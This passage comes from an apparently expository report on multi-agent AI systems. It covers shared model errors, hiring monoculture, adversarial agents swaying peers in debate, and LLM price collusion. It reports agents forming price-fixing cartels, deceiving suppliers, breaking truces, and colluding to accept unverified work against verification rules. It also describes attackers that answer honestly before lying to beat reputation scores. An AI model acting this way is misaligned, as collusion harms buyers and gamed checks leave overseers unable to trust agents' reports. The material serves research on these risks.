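Average correlations between pairs of agents can also fail to show how often all the agents are wrong together. If three agents are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, all three might never be wrong together, or they might be wrong together a quarter of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same question. No method that picks one of the models' answers can get those questions right, whether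 it uses voting or sends each question to the most suitable model. All 67 models in Chen's pool, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from the measured correlations between the models was only 2.3%. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from an older study, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

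Copies of a single model are even more alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on its game-building task, 18 of them each created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In another experiment, agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all of them do better if nobody does. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

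### Rejected by every employer

Shared mistakes raise a question of equity when they repeatedly harm the same person. If every employer screens applicants with similar software, an applicant it underrates may be rejected by all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) acknowledged this worry in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* and proved that a shared algorithm can also leave the employers worse off, even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

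In their model, two firms take turns in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm, and a ranking becomes half as likely for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's own recruiters then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time. A vendor offers both firms a slightly better algorithm, which multiplies the likelihood by 0.46 for each wrong pair and ranks the best candidate first 60% of the time. Each firm gains by switching, whatever the other does. But if both switch, the second firm to hire uses the same ranking as the first instead of an independent one. The two hires are then worth 2.472 together on average, compared with 2.483 when both firms relied on their recruiters.

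As with the shortcut in Braess's network, the choices that are best for each party individually make the overall outcome worse, although the loss here is under half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds such losses in a related hiring model and concludes that they do not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to applicants in real hiring, using records from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics advised against 41.8% of applicants for an average position. At that rate, if the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would fail all four, but 10% did. Among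 people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed all ten, also more than chance would produce.

For comparison, the researchers reanalyzed an experiment that had sent 83,000 made-up résumés to 108 large American companies, which did not share a single screening vendor. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every company matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the kinds of job and what counts as success. Pymetrics also reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at several employers. Part of the effect therefore comes from shared data about the applicant, and using different scoring models would not remove that part.

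The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and each of the 939 people with usable results passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job. Under more realistic assumptions, a person would need 25 applications to have less than a 0.1% risk of failing all of them, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The study also found racial disparities. American regulators look for positions where a group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. About 11% of positions failed this test for Black applicants, and those positions attracted 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Combining the positions hides the problem, because the overall success rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white ones, a ratio of 0.9. The researchers could not determine whether sharing a vendor caused the disparities,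 because they had no equivalent records from employers with separate vendors.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the number of jobs matters more than the number of algorithms. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Even if all firms rank applicants identically, someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the second firm's list.

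A simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, in which 20 language models rated real résumés, shows how much depends on this assumption. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the choices had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit. When each firm had one job to fill and kept making offers until somebody accepted, the people who found work were better off if all the firms used the same model. A few applicants then received most of the offers and could choose the job they liked best. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. A person who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times when the firms chose at random.

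Hedden and Raghavan's point about numbers is sound, but it concerns a single round of hiring. Over a career, it matters whether the same ten people miss out every time. The drivers in Pigou's example could take turns on the slow road. Varied or changing algorithms would similarly spread rejections among applicants, while one fixed algorithm used everywhere would keep rejecting the same people.

### Facts that only one agent knows

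Voting uses each agent's conclusion and ignores its reasons. Discussion ought to do better when the agents know different things, and Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks from social psychology. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four know favor the wrong option. Each agent also has facts of its own, which favor the right option once the group combines them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same design and explains that giving all the facts to a single agent shows whether a failure comes from the discussion or from poor reasoning.

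In Anthropic's test, the discussion caused the failure. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other Claude models did so in between 17% and 36%, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts were misleading. Human groups fail in the same way. Members discuss what everybody already knows, and a member who holds a fact the others lack either withholds it or drops it once the others agree.

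This result supports central control to the extent that a controller can collect the facts. The single agent was given all the facts without having to collect them, which Hayek thought a planner could not expect. A manager who had to question three colleagues might miss the same facts as the group did. But the result undermines the idea that agents will pool their local knowledge just because they can talk.

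A second experiment tested the opposite skill, knowing when to ignore a colleague. One agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scouts described parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. On the routing task, Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often the scout lied. The accuracy of the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62% as the scout lied more often.

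Across the two experiments, an agent that gives more trust to a claim made by only one agent will do better on hidden profiles and worse with the lying scout. Anthropic concludes that no general level of trust can fix both problems, and that human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness.

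### A liar in the center or among peers

The arrangement of a team determines how far one agent's lies can travel. An orchestrator and its workers form a star network, with the orchestrator as the hub, while a team of peers forms a fully connected network. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, compared the two using a model that sociologists developed for human opinions. In each round, agent *i* updates its belief *b* as follows:

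*b*ᵢ(next) = *γ* · *s*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*) · *α* · *b*ᵢ(now) + (1 − *γ*) · (1 − *α*) · (weighted average of its neighbors' beliefs)

Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's opinion before the discussion, *γ* is its attachment to that opinion, and *α* is its reluctance to move from its current belief. The agents argue in ordinary language and report how likely they think each answer is, and the researchers fit the formula to those reports. Across six models, the formula accounts for between 85% and 98% of the variation.

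A small example shows why position matters. Six agents discuss a false claim. Five are honest and start with a belief of 0, meaning they reject it. The sixth is hostile and always reports 1. With *γ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0, each honest agent's new belief is half its original opinion and half what it hears. Any honest agent that hears from both the hostile agent and others gives the hostile agent a weight of 0.2.

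If the hostile agent is the hub, the five workers receive messages only from it. Each worker's belief settles at 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, and the average belief of all six agents is 0.58.

If the lying agent is one of six peers, each honest agent hears the lie directly but also hears the other four honest agents. Each honest agent's belief *x* then settles where *x* = 0.5 · (0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · *x*), which gives 0.17. The average belief of all six agents is 0.31.

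If it is a worker at the edge of a star, only the hub receives its signal directly. The hub settles at 0.125 and passes on a weaker signal, so the other workers settle at 0.06. The average is 0.23.

Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions of each question among six LLM agents, one of which was instructed to defend a wrong answer. They counted how many honest agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

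| Position of the hostile agent | Average belief in the example | Honest agents who changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 65% |
| One of six peers | 0.31 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.23 | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so it is a coincidence that their numbers are close in the example. The model predicts the order, which held for each of the six models.

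A star with an honest hub is the safest arrangement in these results, although they are often used as a reason to prefer peers. Whether a star or a group of peers is safer overall depends on how likely the hub is to be the bad agent. If each of the six agents is equally likely to go wrong, the expected damage in a star is (65 + 5 · 24) / 6, or about 31%, which is close to the 33% among peers. Peers have the advantage once the chance that the bad agent is the hub exceeds roughly 22%. Peers therefore cope about as well as a star with random faults, and better with an attacker who can choose a target.

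If the honest agents give equal weight to all their neighbors, the influence of one hostile peer shrinks toward zero as the group grows, and so does the influence of a hostile worker at the edge of a star network. A hostile hub, however, keeps its influence over every worker no matter how many there are. In all of these arrangements, honest agents need to give some weight to their first opinions, because otherwise a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings every agent connected to it to the same opinion.

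El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, studied a lie about intentions rather than facts. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for a part of a system that may fail in any way, including by lying.) Four agents played the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player earns 10 if all four hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare always earns 3, and a player who hunts the stag earns nothing unless all the others do too. Before each round, every agent announced one word. The liar always announced "stag" and hunted a hare.

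One liar makes success impossible under the rules of the game. Honest agents still chose the stag, the cooperative move, 50% of the time over five rounds when everyone heard everyone, 28% of the time in a star with an honest hub, and 13% of the time in a star with a lying hub. El Mir and colleagues treat this fall in cooperation as damage done by the star. But because cooperation could not succeed, the groups that gave it up sooner lost less. Honest agents earned 1.5 per round when everyone heard everyone, 2.2 with an honest hub and 2.6 with a lying one.

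Even without a liar, the agents rarely cooperated when the researchers told them that each could hear only some of the others. All four hunted the stag together in 5% of rounds in a ring, where each agent hears two neighbors, and never in a star. When the researchers limited the messages in the same way but didn't tell the agents, all four hunted together in 100% of rounds in the ring and 80% in the star. In that version the agents also weren't told how many players there were, so the warning may not explain the whole difference. The results still suggest that agents can stop cooperating because they know that something is hidden from them, even if nothing they hear is false.

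### Different models, separate evidence and reputation

Defenders of multi-agent systems answer most of this evidence by arguing that the tested systems were badly designed, and that agents built on different models should make different mistakes. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) describes a line of research that makes this case. Ethereum's developers maintain several independent versions of its software for the same reason.

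The evidence for mixing models is weaker than the argument for it. Chen found that when the models were equally good, a group with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from one model. But models are seldom equally good. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) had three small models debate their answers and found that mixed teams mostly scored between the worst and the best single-model teams. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed pairs of small models did worse than the better single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, a mixed team was right 62.0% of the time, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% for single-model teams of its two models.

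Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing helps so little when one model checks another. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two agents each have an error rate of 20%. Cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

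Those correlations are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read models' verdicts from their internal activity, and measured correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Pairing models from different families reduced the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of classifier the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using a more accurate checker helped more than using one from a different family.

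Discussion can also reduce the differences agents start with. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used five models from five developers on two creative tasks. Debate raised the quality of their ideas from about 79 to 85 points, but made the ideas less varied than a simple vote did. A modified form of debate kept most of the quality and produced more variety than voting. As a control, Fadel et al. (*Redundancy Is Not Independence*, 2026) ran the same agents alone for the same number of rounds, because agents may converge on one opinion even without hearing from each other.

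Another approach is to give each agent separate evidence, which makes them less likely to make the same mistake but leaves each one knowing less. This trade-off can be worthwhile, since a majority vote of five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time is more accurate than a vote of five identical agents that are right 80% of the time. But the separate evidence can also go unused. In the hidden-profile tests, each agent's separate evidence was the decisive part, and most groups lost it in discussion.

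Neither remedy needs a decentralized system. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms together use more information than a single one of similar quality. They point out that one decision-maker could combine all of those algorithms and do at least as well, although they doubt that this is always practical.

Reputation scores have worked best so far, at least against agents that lie. Abedini and colleagues scored each agent on how many of ten warm-up questions it answered correctly, and told the other agents to give more weight to those with high scores. The table shows the percentage of honest agents that the attacker turned from a right answer to a wrong one. The last two columns are for an attacker that answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts lying.

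| Model | No scores | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, clever attacker | Scores with later updates, clever attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores worked well against an attacker who lied from the start but backfired against one who waited before lying. With GPT-OSS 120B, the attacker who waited succeeded ten times as often as with no scores. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions undid most of the damage. For three of the five models, though, the attacker who waited still did better than an ordinary attacker who faced no defense.

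The scores also came from a central authority, the system's owner, who knew the correct answers to the test questions, calculated each agent's reputation and inserted it into the messages. The agents could not see or change their own scores. Abedini and colleagues leave a version without such an owner to future work. Agents that meet in an open market have no comparable system yet. Anthropic observes that they arrive without a reputation to lose or a colleague who remembers them.

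## Sellers that use AI agents to set prices

Agents that agree with each other too readily worsen a team's answers, and if they set prices for rival sellers, customers pay more. A market is a multi-agent ecosystem that works because its members compete. If one shop charges far more than its costs, another can win its customers by charging a little less. Repeated undercutting pushes the price down toward cost, without a central planner having to know what anything costs to make.

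Having many separate sellers protects buyers only as long as those sellers find it worthwhile to undercut one another. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects a price cut to provoke the others. Ownership and decisions remain spread over many firms, but buyers pay roughly what a monopolist would charge.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose *n* sellers with equal costs offer the same product and share a monopoly profit of *M* equally in every period. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes nearly all of *M* once, but a price war then leaves it with nothing. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. Keeping the price high is worth

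(*M*/*n*) · (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = (*M*/*n*) / (1 − *δ*)

and undercutting is worth *M*. The high price can therefore last if

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

That is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Each additional seller reduces everyone's share of the monopoly profit but doesn't change the gain from undercutting, so collusion should get harder with more sellers.

In practice, impatience does little to prevent collusion. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 0.9999 dollars today, so sellers that change their prices daily meet the condition even when there are more than 7,000 of them. But meeting the condition only makes collusion possible. Sellers must also settle on a price without talking, notice when someone undercuts it, and believe that the others will retaliate.

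In most of the experiments, the products differ slightly, so a price cut wins only some of the rivals' customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers and a cost of 1.00 per unit. The competitive price, at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone, is 1.33, and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller earns 0.201 per period at the monopoly price and 0.082 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price can earn at most about 0.355 for one period. Collusion can last if *δ* is at least (0.355 − 0.201) / (0.355 − 0.082), or about 0.56, compared with 0.75 for four sellers of identical products.

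If all four sellers in the same market collude to raise the price from the competitive level to the monopoly level, buyers lose 0.66 per period, about 65% of what they were gaining from the market. Sellers gain 0.48 of that, and the other 0.18 is lost because some people stop buying. The total surplus, which is the combined gains of buyers and sellers, falls by only 13%.

### Two sellers and a plain instruction

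Early experiments used simpler software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) studied sellers that used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit each choice tends to bring. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish a rival's price cut, and then to return gradually to the high price. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them.

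LLMs don't need that training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) puts LLM agents into the same market. Two firms set prices in each of 300 periods. Each agent sees both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with the plans and insights it wrote down in the previous period. It does not know how demand depends on price or that its rival is a computer program. The researchers instruct each agent to set prices that maximize the user's long-run profit, without mentioning colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

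The researchers used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. They tested two versions of the instruction in 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more.

Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level. Agents whose instructions mentioned undercutting settled at 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The others charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their profits were close to the highest that two firms could earn together. Agents with either version answered yes 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more,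 so the remark about undercutting gave them no new information. A merchant could therefore raise prices across a market with a phrase that no regulator would find suspicious.

Agents that charged more also wrote more often in their plans about avoiding price wars, which suggested a reason for their higher prices. To test whether such text affects prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of a finished game, replaced the agent's plan with a warning about price wars, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. When the researchers implanted plans to undercut the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038. Both tests erased the insights, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Warnings about price wars do raise prices, but 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and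 monopoly prices, so this test directly accounts for only a small part of the markup.

The agents' retaliation was also mild. When one firm's price was 10 cents lower, its rival's next price was about 1 cent lower with the first instruction and 0.2 cents lower with the one about undercutting. The textbook argument relies on the threat of a ruinous price war. These agents may have priced to avoid a punishment that they seldom carried out, although a larger price cut might have provoked a stronger response.

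Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one firm had a better product, and when the two firms used different versions of the instruction. In the last case, the agent whose instruction mentioned undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. Another version included a statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This should make collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed, at 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

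In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instruction that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79 (median 1.72), and profits were still above the competitive level, 43% of the way to the monopoly level.

### More sellers and different models

Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that all had the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic also describes this as collusion and links it to the tendency of identical models to make identical choices. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers of the same product would also charge the same price, close to cost, under full competition.

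Results from other experiments are mixed on whether more sellers help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and gave them longer or shorter periods over which to maximize profit. In the table, "patient" agents are those with longer periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
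| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the same model | 21% |

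These results mostly fit the theory. An impatient seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot punish a price cut. The high figure for three sellers does not fit, although three sellers took longer than two to settle on a price. The effect of patience also seems to contradict the GPT-4 result, but telling an agent to prefer early profit is weaker than giving it a short horizon.

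The choice of model can affect prices more than the number of sellers does. In Lee's market, four agents set prices for 200 periods without communicating, with 20 runs for each combination of models. All the models were cheap and did little or no reasoning before answering. The table gives the average price and the extra profit, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

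| Four sellers | Extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Four Claude sellers charged over 40% more than the competitive price, while the four DeepSeek-R1 sellers tested by Keppo and colleagues charged 11% more. Sellers can harm buyers by pricing badly as well as by colluding. In most runs, the GPT-5 nano sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. Buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel, and the sellers made less profit than competitive sellers would have.

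Mixing all four models lowered the price, but mixing Claude and Gemini raised profits. Even the benefit of the full mixture is uncertain, because its effect on profit is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested (p = 0.117).

The sellers also shared the gains unequally. Gemini agents always started at a price of 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, and Gemini's price usually ended up highest. This helped keep prices high, but Gemini's rivals charged a few cents less and sold more, so Gemini earned less of the extra profit than Claude or DeepSeek.

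### Cartels among vending machines

Agents in the pricing games without a private channel could only watch each other's prices, but in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, they can also negotiate. The agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and try to make as much money as possible. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the simulation.

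The cartels were often unstable. In July, Reece (2026) quoted TechCrunch's account of a game in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance at everyone's customers, which is the temptation in the textbook condition. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined several schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved toward similar schemes.

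The tendency to form cartels varied between models. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic attributed Claude's behavior to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left these out for Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs, which ran the tests, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. Collusion then returned with Claude Fable 5, which was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

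By September, the newest models tested had stopped colluding, at least in the four Arena games reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Four games are too few to rule out collusion, and all three models deceived their suppliers. If Anthropic's explanation is right, one developer's training decision can change the behavior of every shop that uses its model.

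### Whether collusion outlasts its cause

Q-learning programs usually stop colluding when they are paired with a new rival, because each has adapted to the rival it trained with. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether LLM agents also stop, using a task in which two agents check each other's work.

In each episode, each agent decides whether a piece of code has a bug. It may accept its partner's answer only after reading the complete log of the partner's work, but the logs are far too long to fit in the agents' messages, so the rules require both agents to reject. However, an agent earns 10 points for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Since the answers are usually right, accepting usually earns the points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

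Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models, each after a pair of agents had colluded twice, and continued every history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
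| Reward stops and a notice says so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Two new agents, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the reward did little to stop the collusion, and an unexplained penalty did not reliably stop it either. Replacing one agent ended the collusion when there was no reward, but only because the newcomer always rejected. The agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both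 agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was built on a different model.

The agents' memories kept the behavior going. Wiping both memories ended it in every case, but removing only the messages, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts usually did not. The most dependable remedy was to fix the original problem by letting the agents send complete logs. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty answers, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135.

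"Collusion" may be too strong a word for this. The agents faced a rule that nobody could satisfy in a useful way, and accepting a good summary was a reasonable response. The behavior that persisted looks more like a bad habit than a conspiracy, because in follow-up tests colluding GPT-6-Luna agents never lied to an auditor to protect a partner and rarely accepted work that the partner had admitted might be wrong.

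It is also unclear whether the result applies to prices. Cahyono ran Fish and colleagues' two-seller pricing game with GPT-6-Luna, and the sellers colluded in three of five markets. Replacing one seller disrupted the collusion, but the new seller opened with a price above the monopoly level, so prices rose instead of becoming more competitive. Cahyono does not count this as a usable test, because new agents did not compete by default.

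### Gas stations and other real markets

The best evidence from real markets comes from older pricing software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2024) studied German gas stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. According to Lee's summary, profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that margins rose because of how the two programs reacted to each other. If the software had only helped a station judge demand or costs better, a single adopter should have gained too.

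*The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of firms. Fish and colleagues cite its findings that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because a firm can also raise its markup by cutting costs or by learning which customers will pay more. Firms that adopt AI may also have differed from others before they adopted it.

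Neither study is about LLM agents, which firms have only recently begun to use for pricing. Delta Air Lines, for example, uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

### How strong is the case?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that the laboratory results will carry over to real markets. In the experiments, the same few sellers meet hundreds of times, costs never change and no newcomer enters the market. Keppo and colleagues argue that real firms differ in their patience, data and software, and that several of these differences weaken collusion. Even one well-designed competitor might be enough to break it up. Cahyono cites *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina and colleagues, 2025), in which a single participant can do this with a "no-regret" strategy, one that in the long run does at least as well as the best fixed choice would have done.

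High prices also don't prove that sellers are colluding. Some economists argue that Q-learning programs only appear to collude because they stop experimenting too early. GPT-5 nano and the newcomers in Cahyono's pricing game charged more than the monopoly price, which hurt them as well as buyers. Although the distinction hardly matters to buyers, regulators need to make it because measures against collusion will not fix prices that are high by mistake.

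Dividing control among many sellers therefore does not guarantee competitive prices. That is not a reason to have a single seller, which would charge the monopoly price from the start. Most proposed remedies keep the many sellers and add a central authority that enforces rules but does not set prices.

### Platform rules and antitrust law

An online marketplace can make undercutting more rewarding by displaying cheaper sellers more prominently. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, but they used Q-learning programs, so their results may not hold for LLM agents. In Lee's market, such a rule would make the products compete more like identical ones, which would raise the threshold for collusion from 0.56 toward 0.75.

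A platform that is supposed to protect buyers may also have interests of its own. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Buyers then need protection from the platform as well as the sellers.

Telling agents not to collude is easier, but the evidence conflicts on whether it works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. *Institutional AI* tested pairs of sellers that chose how much to produce, and found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but an outside mechanism that enforced the rules did. Asking a model whether it will cause collusion is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

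Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors. The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena meet this requirement because the agents proposed minimum prices to each other and accepted them. The agents in the two-seller game made no agreement, so a court might find nothing to punish even though buyers paid nearly as much. In May 2026, a senior official at the US Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that they must understand how their pricing technology works. The warning puts pressure on firms to check their agents, but it does not make high prices illegal without an agreement.

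The department has also challenged information sharing, in a case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The experiment by Keppo and colleagues supports this approach, since giving one seller less data reduced the markup from 22% to 7%. Public prices are harder to restrict. Anthropic's agents used listings to match each other's prices, but customers need the same listings to find the cheapest seller.

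Deciding who is liable would also be difficult. In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that kept the price high was seldom the one that profited most, so punishing only that seller would spare the followers that collected most of the gains. If every seller that charged a high price were liable, that would include sellers that had only responded to the market.

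## Agents that bargain for people, and central matching

When sellers post prices, a buyer can only accept one or look elsewhere. An AI agent can bargain for people who dislike bargaining or have no time for it. If the seller has an agent too, the two may find trades that their owners would have missed. How the owners divide the gain depends partly on whose agent is better.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this kind of bargaining with real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

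Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants did not know how the markets differed or which market's deals would be carried out. In the market whose deals were carried out, which used only Opus, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to hand over the goods.

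The random assignment in the mixed markets shows what a weaker agent costs its owner.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

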